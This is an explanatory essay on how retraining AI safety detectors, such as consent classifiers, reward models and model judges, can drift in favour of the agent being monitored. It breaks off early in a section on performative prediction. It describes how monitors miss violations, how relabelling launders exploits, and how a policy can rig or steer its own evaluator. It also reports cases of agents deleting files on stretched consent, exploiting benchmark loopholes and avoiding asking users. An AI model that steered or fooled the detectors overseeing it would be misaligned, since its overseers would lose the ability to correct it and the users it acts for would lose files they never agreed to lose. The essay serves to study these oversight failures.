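# When Retraining a Safety Detector Moves It in Favour of the Policy It Monitors

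## What is a safety detector, and why is it retrained?

A safety detector is a trained model that decides whether an AI system's behaviour falls under a concept, such as "deception" or "deleting data without consent". The monitored system is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps situations to actions. A detector can block an action before it runs, count violations in an evaluation, or supply part of the reward that shapes the policy in training. Developers retrain detectors often, because early versions make mistakes and the behaviour they judge keeps changing. Most retraining aims at a *correction*, a change that brings the detector closer to the intended concept. But the examples for retraining often come from the policy itself, and the people who choose the labels may want the policy to pass. As a result, developers can record a change as a correction when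 it is *favourable drift*, which moves the detector away from the concept and towards accepting what the policy already does.

### A rule in words and the detector underneath

Software needs a detector to apply a rule such as "never delete a user's files without consent". The detector determines which commands count as "delete" and which messages count as "consent", so retraining it changes what the rule forbids, even if the wording stays the same.

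The same dependence appears in work on formal task specifications, even though their rules are exact. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that gives reward when certain events happen in a certain order, for example "reach the coffee machine, then the office". A *labelling function* first has to turn raw observations into these events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labelling function. Real sensors and AI models rarely provide one.

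*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a mining robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it works from an estimated probability of gold for each cell of a grid. The simplest method tested counts a cell as gold if the estimate is at least 50%. One pyrite cell close by had an estimate of 0.6, and the trained robot often dug there and headed straight for the depot. Although the stated task was still to deliver gold, it had in effect become to deliver whatever had an estimate of 0.5 or more.

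Even the word "delete" in the deletion rule needs interpreting. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about folder links, which make one folder appear inside another. A command that seems to clear out a link can follow it and delete the files it points to.

"Consent" is harder because the command doesn't show it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built fifty scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked the delegation. Three security experts labelled the 200 resulting contexts independently and all agreed on 186. So people can apply the concept quite consistently when the evidence is available, but often it isn't. In a test case from Yang, Zhou and colleagues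 (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, a user asks a coding agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The agent proposes deleting another user's files, and the automatic checker approves. When one added sentence limits the request to the user's own files, the checker blocks the identical command.

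### A coding agent and its consent detector

Suppose a coding agent is working in a long session on a user's computer. Early on, it asks whether it may delete an old build folder, and the user answers, "Sure, clean up whatever you don't need." Two hours later the disk is nearly full, and the agent issues a command to delete a folder of raw measurements that its current task does not use. A consent detector checks the user's messages and the pending command before each deletion. It allows this one because the session contains an approval that mentions cleaning up, even though the user never agreed to lose the measurements.

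The agent has treated a vague earlier approval as consent to delete. This is an *exploit*, meaning behaviour that the detector scores well even though it violates the concept the detector should track. An exploit need not be intentional, and the agent may only have been trying to free some disk space.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a very similar case in practice. A classifier stands in for the human approver in the company's coding agent. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the system strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes),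 which does not cover overwriting the branch's history, or had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

### Errors, threshold and boundary

Call a case positive if it is a deletion without consent, since that is what the detector exists to catch. A *false positive* is a deletion that the user did agree to and the detector blocks anyway. A *false negative* is a deletion without consent that gets through, as with the measurements folder. Each rate has its own denominator:

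$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{consented deletions blocked}}{\text{all consented deletions}}$$

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{\text{unconsented deletions allowed}}{\text{all unconsented deletions}}$$

(Yang and colleagues use the plainer names "false-block rate" and "miss rate" for the same two quantities.)

Many detectors output a score and apply a cut-off, called the *decision threshold*. Suppose the consent detector gives each deletion a score between 0 and 1, its estimate that consent is missing, and blocks deletions that score 0.5 or above. The threshold produces the *boundary* between cases that fall under the concept and cases that do not. If deleting the measurements folder scores 0.4, the deletion goes through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block it, but would also block a deletion that scores 0.35, such as removing a temporary file the user plainly asked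 to have removed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and an engineer can move it back in a minute. Retraining is different because it changes the scores. If the new training labels treat "clean up whatever you don't need" as consent, the score for deleting the measurements folder may drop to 0.05, below the scores of hundreds of harmless deletions. No usable threshold would then catch it, because any threshold low enough to do so would also block those harmless deletions.

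Anthropic's classifier shows that reducing false alarms can sharply increase missed violations. Its fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second stage reasons only about the calls the first stage flagged, so it can only turn blocks into approvals. With both stages running, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false-negative rate rose to 17%. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

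Either rate alone can mislead. When Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's recorded permission checks to a stronger model, it refused to answer all 197 checks that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses on out-of-scope actions fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

False positives can also reduce safety indirectly. Jing and colleagues note that users who keep running into wrongful denials may switch the guardrail off or grant the agent broader permissions. Going back to asking the user every time is not obviously better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for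 the classifier. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### Reward models and model judges

A classifier that blocks commands is the easiest detector to picture. Two other kinds matter as much, because developers train policies directly against them.

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a model $r$ that gives each response a number, so that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

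$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training then pushes the policy towards responses with high $r$. This procedure doesn't mention consent, but the reward model's scores implicitly set a boundary between when the agent should ask and when it can rely on an earlier approval. For example, the agent might stop to ask about the measurements folder in one session transcript, and delete the folder and finish sooner in another. If the reward model scores the second transcript higher, the policy will learn to treat the old approval as sufficient.

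A *model judge* is a language model that scores or labels another model's outputs, usually from written instructions. The rule's text sits in the prompt, but the verdict can still depend on which model is used. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gave five open-weight models the same 56 rules, adapted from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude, and asked whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. A single dissenter is enough to count as disagreement, and some of the rules are very vague, such as one that asks responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Judges should agree more often on a rule about deleting files. Still, swapping one judge for another moved the boundary on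 many rules without any change to the labels or the rule's wording.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models, AI judges and programmatic checkers such as unit tests as one kind of object, an evaluator $e(x,y)$ that stands in for a richer objective nobody can measure directly. Each evaluator reduces many considerations to a score or a verdict, so quite different behaviours can receive the same result. For example, a detector that looks only for some sign of approval cannot distinguish careful consent from stretched consent.

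### The retraining loop

For the coding agent, one round of retraining goes like this:

1. The policy acts. The agent works through thousands of sessions and issues deletions.
2. The detector scores each deletion and blocks those at or above the threshold.
3. Someone selects cases for review, since no team can look at everything. Borderline scores, user complaints and incident reports are the usual sources.
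4. Someone labels them. A reviewer or a model judge decides, case by case, whether the user had consented.
5. Developers refit the detector on the enlarged set of labels. With a model judge, "refitting" may mean new instructions or more context instead of new weights.
6. An *acceptance gate*, the rule that decides whether a new version replaces the old one, compares the two on some test and lets the new one through.
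7. Developers optimize the policy again, either by training it on the new detector's scores or by picking the policy version with the fewest detected violations. The agent that comes out produces the sessions for the next round.

The policy's behaviour affects every step, starting with the first. If the agent constantly relies on vague approvals, they fill the review queue. Reviewers' decisions about them are then used to retrain the detector that will score the next agent.

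Selection also leaves gaps that later steps cannot fill. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A deletion that nobody noticed could not be in that set, and deletions with a plausible-looking approval are probably among the easiest to miss.

A two-week exercise that Anthropic ran with Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, shows part of the loop. Apollo planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and shared some that had got past the classifier. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed and let through about 2% of those the old version had caught.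 Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This setting was about as favourable to a real correction as one could arrange, because the cases came from an outside party rather than from the agent's own habits, and the developers had no access to the test set. Even so, the change introduced some new misses. Anthropic's two accounts describe the classifier as a check on a running agent and do not mention the loop's seventh step, training the agent on the classifier's verdicts.

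Developers routinely update other evaluators too. Wang and colleagues describe a general cycle in which developers retrain reward models, rewrite constitutions and strengthen judges, then optimize the policy against the updated evaluators. Each improvement to the evaluator changes the environment in which the policy learns.

### Why a detector cannot be left alone

Given those risks, freezing the detector might look like the safe choice. It would not stay accurate for long.

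Detectors are retrained partly because their inputs change. Agents get new tools, and a routine code push becomes a leak if it goes to a public repository instead of the team's private one. Anthropic's classifier originally had no explicit rule for this, but it now checks the destination before the action runs. The model underlying a detector can also change. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company first described it, and on Claude Sonnet 5 by the time Yang and colleagues tested it.

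Errors found in use are another reason to retrain a detector, though retraining isn't always the best repair. Yang and colleagues ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files, and found that the agents' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. The checkers blocked authorized actions about as often as unauthorized ones, with no statistically significant difference. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, because the benchmark keeps its requests ambiguous on purpose. When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they wrongly blocked fewer authorized actions too. Much of what looked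 like bad judgement therefore came from unstated limits, which are better fixed by adding a sentence to the request than by relabelling cases and refitting the detector.

The third reason is optimization. A detector is most reliable on cases like those in its training data, and training a policy against it moves the policy away from such cases and towards whatever scores well. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from a reference model, but Wang and colleagues note that this penalty measures how much the outputs have changed and not the direction of the change, so it barely penalizes a small shift that happens to fool the evaluator. They cite experiments by Gao and others in which the gap between the score and true quality grew predictably as optimization got stronger.

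Li and colleagues saw behaviour settle in a blind spot in a simulated driving task. The agent had to fetch a package and return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its only camera faced forward. An agent relying on yes-or-no guesses about whether it had run the light often reversed through the crossing, where it could not see the colour. Rewards during training were based on the light's true colour, so the agent was not being rewarded for a detector's mistake. When a detector's scores do feed into the reward, the agent should be drawn more strongly to such blind spots.

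Running the detector again does not help, because its errors repeat. In the gold-mining task, a second method treated each dig at the same cell as new evidence. If the estimate for a cell was 0.3, the estimated probability of having found gold rose to $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, or 0.51 after two. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell holds gold. The trained robot dug at one spot repeatedly. A consent detector that misreads "clean up whatever you don't need" will misread it before every deletion in the session, and an agent that has learned to rely on such phrases will keep producing them until someone changes the detector.

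## What separates a correction from drift in the policy's favour?

Any change to a detector raises two separate questions. Does the new version treat the policy more leniently than the old one did? And is it closer to the intended concept? It is easy to run them together, because a detector that has become more lenient looks like one that somebody has weakened. But the only way to fix a false alarm is to let the action through, so many true corrections favour the policy. All four combinations can occur with the coding agent:

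| | Closer to the concept | Further from the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the agent | The user asked the agent to remove a temporary file. The old detector blocked this and the new one allows it. | The agent wants to delete a shared results folder because the user once said "clean up whatever you don't need". The old detector blocked this and the new one allows it. |
| Goes against the agent | The old detector let the agent delete the raw measurements on the strength of the same remark. The new one blocks it. | The user named an old build folder and asked the agent to delete it. The old detector allowed this. The new one blocks it, because after an incident reviewers labelled every folder deletion as unconsented. |

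Call an item a *flip* if the old and new detectors give opposite verdicts on it. If the concept settles the case at all, exactly one of them is right, so each flip belongs in one cell of the table. A whole round of retraining usually produces flips in several cells. Suppose it turns 100 blocks into approvals, and the user had consented in 90 of those cases. If a wrongful block costs the user $a$ and a deletion without consent costs $b$, the new version is better only when

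$$90a > 10b$$

The trade is worthwhile only if losing a folder without consent is less than nine times as bad as a needless interruption. That may be true for temporary files, but it probably isn't for raw measurements. The second stage of Anthropic's permission classifier made a similar trade.

Benchmarks offer clear cases of corrections that favour the system under test. In τ-bench, an AI agent serves simulated airline customers under written rules, and a grader compares its actions with an answer key. Princeton University's HAL agent leaderboard has a curated version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that required cancelling flights the rules forbid cancelling, so an agent lost marks for correctly refusing. Dropping those tasks favours such an agent by removing a penalty it didn't deserve.

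Whether a change is favourable also depends on the policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and found seven airline tasks where the rules support more than one answer but the answer key accepts only one. Excluding these tasks would raise GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, but those of Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 by less than one percentage point each.

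### How relabelling launders an exploit

*Laundering* means relabelling an exploit as acceptable, so that it no longer counts as an error in later measurements. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 of the coding agent's deletions, 100 of them made without consent. In 40 of those 100, the agent relied on a vague approval such as "clean up whatever you don't need". The detector blocks 20 of these 40 and 50 of the other 60.

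An engineer contests the 20 blocks, pointing out that the users did ask for a clean-up. A reviewer finds this reasonable and adds a line to the labelling guide saying that a general request to clean up covers any file the current task does not use. Annotators apply the new line to both the test set and the training data. Developers refit the detector, which now allows all 40 deletions and otherwise behaves as before.

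| | Old detector, original labels | New detector, new labels | New detector, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconsented deletions allowed | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Consented deletions blocked | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 18 of 940 (1.9%) | 18 of 900 (2.0%) |

A team that looks only at current labels sees the first two columns, where the miss rate has nearly halved and the share of the agent's deletions that count as violations has dropped from 10% to 6%, even though the 1,000 deletions are the same. Judged by the original labels, the detector now misses half of the violations. Rescoring the old detector on the new labels would not reveal the problem either. Twenty of its correct blocks would now count as false alarms, which would double its false-positive rate to 4.0% and make replacing it look justified.

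Anthropic published conflicting descriptions of a flag like this from its tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5. The τ²-bench rules forbid changing a basic economy flight but let any passenger change cabin. The model upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flight. The grader marked this as a failure because the correct response in the answer key was a refusal. Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the model, describes this as loophole exploitation and a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributes the failing mark to a solution that the benchmark did not account for, though it adds that such a path could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

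A labelling instruction based on the announcement's description would have relabelled the failure as a success, but neither document reports that a developer wrote one. The system card advises against using the airline tasks to compare models. It also reports that the behaviour disappeared once the rules stated that they were meant to prevent every path to a modification, so the model could follow the stricter rule when it was explicit.

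### When the concept itself is unclear

Calling a relabelling "laundering" assumes that the new label departs from an intended concept. In the airline benchmark, careful readers disagree about what the rules are meant to require. One clause lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking, and readers differ on whether the customer must actually change or cancel to get it. *PolicyBank* (2026), which studies how agents can refine their reading of written rules, treats the condition as a drafting mistake and gives the intended behaviour as compensation either way. Princeton HAL appears to read the condition literally, since its examples of faulty answer keys include ones that issue certificates without the required preconditions. Cao finds both readings defensible and thinks the key picked the lenient one. The key is therefore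 right, wrong, or one of two acceptable answers, depending on the reader. On the two tasks that depend on this clause, agents matched the key in 1 of 24 runs, and they consistently withheld the certificate.

Cao recommends changing a label when it is wrong under every reading of the rule, and clarifying the rule or accepting more than one answer when several readings are defensible. Changing only the label in the second case decides how to read the rule without telling anyone.

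Some unclear cases come from ordinary vagueness, and a more exact rule can settle them. A consent rule could require the user to name a folder, for example. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts also have another kind of gap, which he called *open texture*. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the non-linguistic facts settle whether it applies. Waismann's examples include a cat that grows gigantic and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. More precise drafting does not remove the problem, because nobody can foresee every case, and so definitions of open terms are, in Waismann's words, "always corrigible or emendable".

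Shapiro and Roberts note that open texture often shows when a background assumption fails. "Mother" was clear enough while the woman who produced the ovum was normally also the one who carried the child. Consent to a deletion also rests on assumptions, such as that whoever received the approval is the one who deletes. If the coding agent passes the clean-up to a second agent, and that agent passes it to a third, it is not obvious whether the user's approval still applies. People can decide the matter one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms (Shapiro and Roberts mention "gestational mother"). The writers of a labelling guide have the same options. They could, for example, separate "approved by name" from "approved in general".

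Other hard cases do have an answer, but the reviewer doesn't know it. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann for not properly separating these cases from those that have no answer. If a labeller can't decide because a message is missing from the transcript, someone should find the message or ask the user before anyone revises the concept.

*Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics* (Koch, 2021) contains a similar contrast. "Fish" once covered whales, and excluding them reflected a scientific discovery. "Meat" once meant almost any solid food, and its meaning narrowed without any such discovery. Finding out that a user never agreed to lose the measurements is like the discovery about whales. Deciding that general approvals are now good enough is more like the change in "meat", although a change log can list both as "label fix".

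### Refining a concept or changing the subject

There are serious reasons to let new cases reshape a concept. If Waismann is right, no definition of consent covers everything in advance, so a team that refuses to revise its definition leaves unforeseen cases to whatever the detector happens to output. Law has long faced this problem. He et al. describe how legislators leave some wording open so that rules can adapt, how agencies turn broad statutes into precise regulations, and how courts bind themselves to earlier rulings. They tried an AI version of this on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of model judges more consistent, and so did telling the judges how to interpret the rules. But a panel can be consistent and still agree on a reading that is too lax.

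Conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts, allows even larger changes. Koch discusses Kate Manne's proposal to use "misogyny" for the social forces that keep women subordinate, rather than in its ordinary sense of hatred felt by individuals. For Koch, it matters whether the new concept picks out something people need to think about, but not whether it revises or replaces the old one. Some concepts have served bad purposes, and it would be perverse to keep them.

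The opposing case goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, who objected that replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones changes the subject. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, puts the objection more generally by saying that someone who asks about the F's and gets an answer about the G's has not had their question answered. A user who reads that 6% of an agent's deletions lacked consent wants to know how often people lose files they never agreed to lose, but under the loosened labelling guide the 6% measures something else.

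Koch's argument gives a developer less justification here than it might seem to. Koch distinguishes choosing a concept from choosing a word, and accepts that keeping an old word for a new concept can cause confusion and miscommunication. With a safety detector, most of the danger comes from keeping the old word, because people who see the published figure read "without consent" and never open the labelling guide. A developer who wants a looser concept can still adopt one under a new name or a numbered version of the definition.

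The concept's purpose also matters. Koch denies that a revision must always preserve a concept's original function, but allows that the function is often worth keeping. That seems true of the consent rule, which exists so that people do not lose files they have not agreed to lose. Nobody proposes giving that up, so reviewers are bound more by the rule's original purpose than by its wording. They may reasonably decide either way about approvals passed between agents, but a reading of "consent" that allows the measurements to disappear defeats the rule's purpose.

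### Testing whether a revision is legitimate

Whoever approves or rejects a relabelling usually has no time to settle what consent is, but can check whether the reason for the change makes sense without mentioning the policy's score. "The user named this folder in the first message" passes this test, and "this category is hurting our safety numbers" fails. Passing is not enough to justify a change, because acceptable reasons are easy to find afterwards. For example, the argument for the cabin upgrade relies on what each airline rule permits and on helping a distressed customer, not on the score, yet the system card describes the conduct as exploiting a loophole.

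Applied too strictly, the same test would also reject good corrections, because an odd score often prompts people to look for an error. On one of the compensation tasks, agents failed in all 12 of Cao's runs. That is a reason to reread the clause but not, by itself, to change the answer. Cao's audit kept these reasons separate by identifying all 17 loopholes from the rule text before examining any agent's runs. This protects against drift better than asking for a plausible reason once the scores are known.

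A second test, which catches selective repairs, requires the new reading to apply to old cases as well. When the maintainers of τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark, revised its airline tasks, they allowed the upgrade-then-change route in one task and refused it in another. According to Cao, they did this through the simulated customers' instructions and left the ambiguous rule as it was. But a consistently lax revision easily passes this test, as in the laundering example, where annotators relabelled all 40 vague approvals the same way. Old cases should also sometimes keep their old labels, because "clean up" meant less when the agent could reach only its own build folder than it does once the agent can delete anything on the disk.

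Reviewers could also judge cases without knowing which system produced them. This removes the temptation to favour a particular model, and there is some reason to expect it to change verdicts. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them showed more concern for fairness and more support for protecting the worst-off. But blind reviewers can still share a mistaken reading. If every agent on the market interprets vague approvals too broadly, hiding the agent's name changes little, and reviewers may recognise the agent by its style anyway.

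These tests are useful for rejecting bad revisions, but passing them does not establish that a revision is good. For example, the proposal "A user who delegates a clean-up also delegates the judgement of what is needed" could pass all of them. It makes no reference to scores, it applies to every past case, and many blind reviewers would probably accept it, yet it would still approve deleting the measurements. To find the flaw, someone would have to ask users whether they had agreed to that kind of loss. Their answers are imperfect evidence too, since a person who has just lost a week of data may misremember how much discretion they gave. Koch doubts that any fixed criterion can decide when a revision is justified, and these cases suggest the same is true for detectors.

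### Drift without anyone intending it

None of this requires bad faith, and the conduct itself can be well meant. According to Anthropic's system card, the airline workarounds seemed to come from empathy for customers in difficulty. In one case a simulated customer needed to rebook after a death in the family, and the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

People can apply a check less strictly without deciding to. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though nobody had told them to lower their standards. Reviewers who label cases for retraining may become more lenient in a similar way.

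Even reviewers with steady standards and no bias can produce drift in the policy's favour if the review queue is skewed towards blocked actions. Users complain about blocked deletions, but a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 contested blocks, of which 700 are false alarms and 300 are correct, and misjudge 10% of each group. They rightly clear 630 false alarms and wrongly leave 70 in place. They also relabel 30 real violations as consented. Every mistake that changes a label favours the agent because the queue contains only blocks.

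Reviewers tend to mislabel the hard cases, which here are mostly vague approvals. Thirty bad labels among 1,000 might do little harm if they were scattered at random, but when most of them are on vague approvals, the refitted detector may learn that "clean up whatever you don't need" counts as consent. It would then stop blocking deletions that rely on the phrase, and they would no longer reach the queue where a reviewer could catch the mistake.

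## Can a policy steer the detector that scores it?

When the coding agent fills the review queue with vague approvals, it influences which detector it will face next. This does no harm if reviewers judge every case correctly, because the agent then only affects what the detector learns about. Steering begins when the agent's behaviour also affects the verdicts. Two bodies of theory deal with this, one on agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it, and the other on predictive models that change the data later used to retrain them.

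### Learning a reward function while maximizing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that does not start with a fixed reward function but works it out along the way, for example by asking people. A *history* $h_n$ is the full sequence of the agent's $n$ actions and the observation that follows each one. A reward function $R$ gives each complete history a number. The learning process, $\rho$, is a rule that turns a history into probabilities over reward functions:

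$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent tries to maximize whichever reward function the process settles on. It can do so by performing well or by steering the process towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

In detector retraining, $R$ corresponds to the retrained detector and $h_n$ to the agent's sessions together with the users' and reviewers' responses. The process $\rho$ covers the labelling guide and the refitting procedure.

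In the ideal case the process is *uninfluenceable*. Let $\mu$ stand for the environment, meaning everything that determines what the agent will observe, and let $\xi$ be the prior probabilities of the possible environments. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments directly, so that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

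The agent's actions appear only in the last factor, as evidence about which environment it is in. The agent can learn the right reward function but cannot change it. For the consent detector, this would mean that the user either agreed to lose the measurements or didn't, and that labelling only reveals which is true.

The weaker property is *unriggability*. Write $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value of this average

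$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

In an honest investigation, the expected result equals the current best estimate, whichever cases the agent produces. Suppose that estimate is a 90% probability that users who say "clean up whatever you don't need" have not agreed to lose raw data. The agent produces a thousand such cases, and reviewers settle the question by asking the users. The estimate will move to 100% or 0%, but its expected value beforehand is still 90%. If the expected result depends on which cases the agent produces, the agent can influence the answer as well as help reveal it.

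### The banker, the doctor and three priors

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer. Satisfying the banker reward function, $R_B$, is worth 10, and satisfying the doctor reward function, $R_D$, is worth 1. The child's rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the parents are likely to say. The last column shows a counterpart for the coding agent, which can work in either of two projects, each with its own review team. The first team to rule on vague approvals decides how the detector treats them.

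| Prior | Property | Counterpart in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker", or both would say "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | The teams would give the same ruling, so it doesn't matter where the agent works. |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each team is equally likely to be strict or lenient, independently of the other. |
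| The mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | One team is known to be lenient, and the agent can work in its project. |

Under the second prior, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the expected reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whichever parent the child asks, which makes the process unriggable. It is still influenceable, as the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" shows. A child who asks the mother becomes certain of $R_B$, which is justified only if $R_B$ is correct in every environment where she says "banker", including this one. A child who asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so by the same reasoning $R_D$ must be correct in this environment. They cannot both be correct, so the choice of parent partly creates the answer.

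Under the third prior, the child picks a career by picking a parent. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ beats the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function taken by itself. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy accept a guaranteed loss under all of them. A coding agent would accept this kind of loss if it ran pointless clean-ups in the lenient team's project just to obtain a ruling.

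In small grid-world experiments, the same paper shows an agent that avoids learning which career its parents want for it. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half, so walking straight to the money has an expected reward of $10/2 - 0.1 = 4.9$. The trained agent does this without asking either parent. It earns −0.1 under the correct reward function, whereas fetching the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A coding agent has a similar incentive if its detector is lenient about deletions the agent never asked the user about. The user might answer with a clear "no", so the agent scores better by relying on the old remark about cleaning up than by asking.

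### Why a steady average is not enough

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The environment responds to actions with the same probabilities under both processes, so the optimal behaviour is also the same.

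This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem establishes only that the expectations match, not that the reward functions behind them are sensible. For the child with four equally likely environments, the construction assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the environment where both parents say "banker", and an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ to the two where they disagree. Once the mother has said "banker", the two remaining possibilities average to exactly $R_B$. But the first of these functions penalises success as a doctor, and no parent recommended such a penalty.

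In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. With or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. After the swap, however, the agent is rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

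A consent detector could fail in the same way. Suppose reviewers always read approvals strictly in one of two projects and loosely in the other, and the agent's behaviour affects which project gets which reading. The detector's average strictness stays the same, so auditing the average would not reveal the problem. But if the project that holds the raw measurements gets the loose reading, the agent can delete those measurements even though the rule was meant to protect them.

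### A counterfactual remedy and its limits

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that *would have been* written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. Formally, the designer fixes a default policy $\pi_0$ and takes the reward functions that this policy would have led to in each environment:

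$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent's real behaviour no longer appears in the formula. In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother. With all four combinations of answers equally likely, an ordinary agent learned to ask the father, who stood closer, and expected to earn 5.2. Scored by the mother's answers, it earned 2.45, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0. The remedy stops an agent from choosing its judge, but it doesn't ensure that the judge is right, which the experiment assumes of the mother.

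A detector's counterfactual labels are the ones reviewers would have given if nobody had optimized the agent against the detector. Nobody can observe these directly. One substitute is a set of labels fixed before the optimization began, but these cannot cover tools created later. Another is an *independent label*, where neither the policy nor its developers could influence the item, its selection or the verdict.

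Someone also has to specify the default policy and define the terms. Armstrong and colleagues point out that "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", and consent is harder to define than either. They also conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Retraining a detector in use is such a modification, so perfect unriggability is an unrealistic standard. It is more useful to ask how far the policy can push the detector, and in which direction.

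### Retraining can settle in the wrong place

The second body of theory doesn't assume an agent with goals. Predictions are *performative* when acting on them changes what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers optimize a model, deploying it shifts the data, and developers optimize it again.

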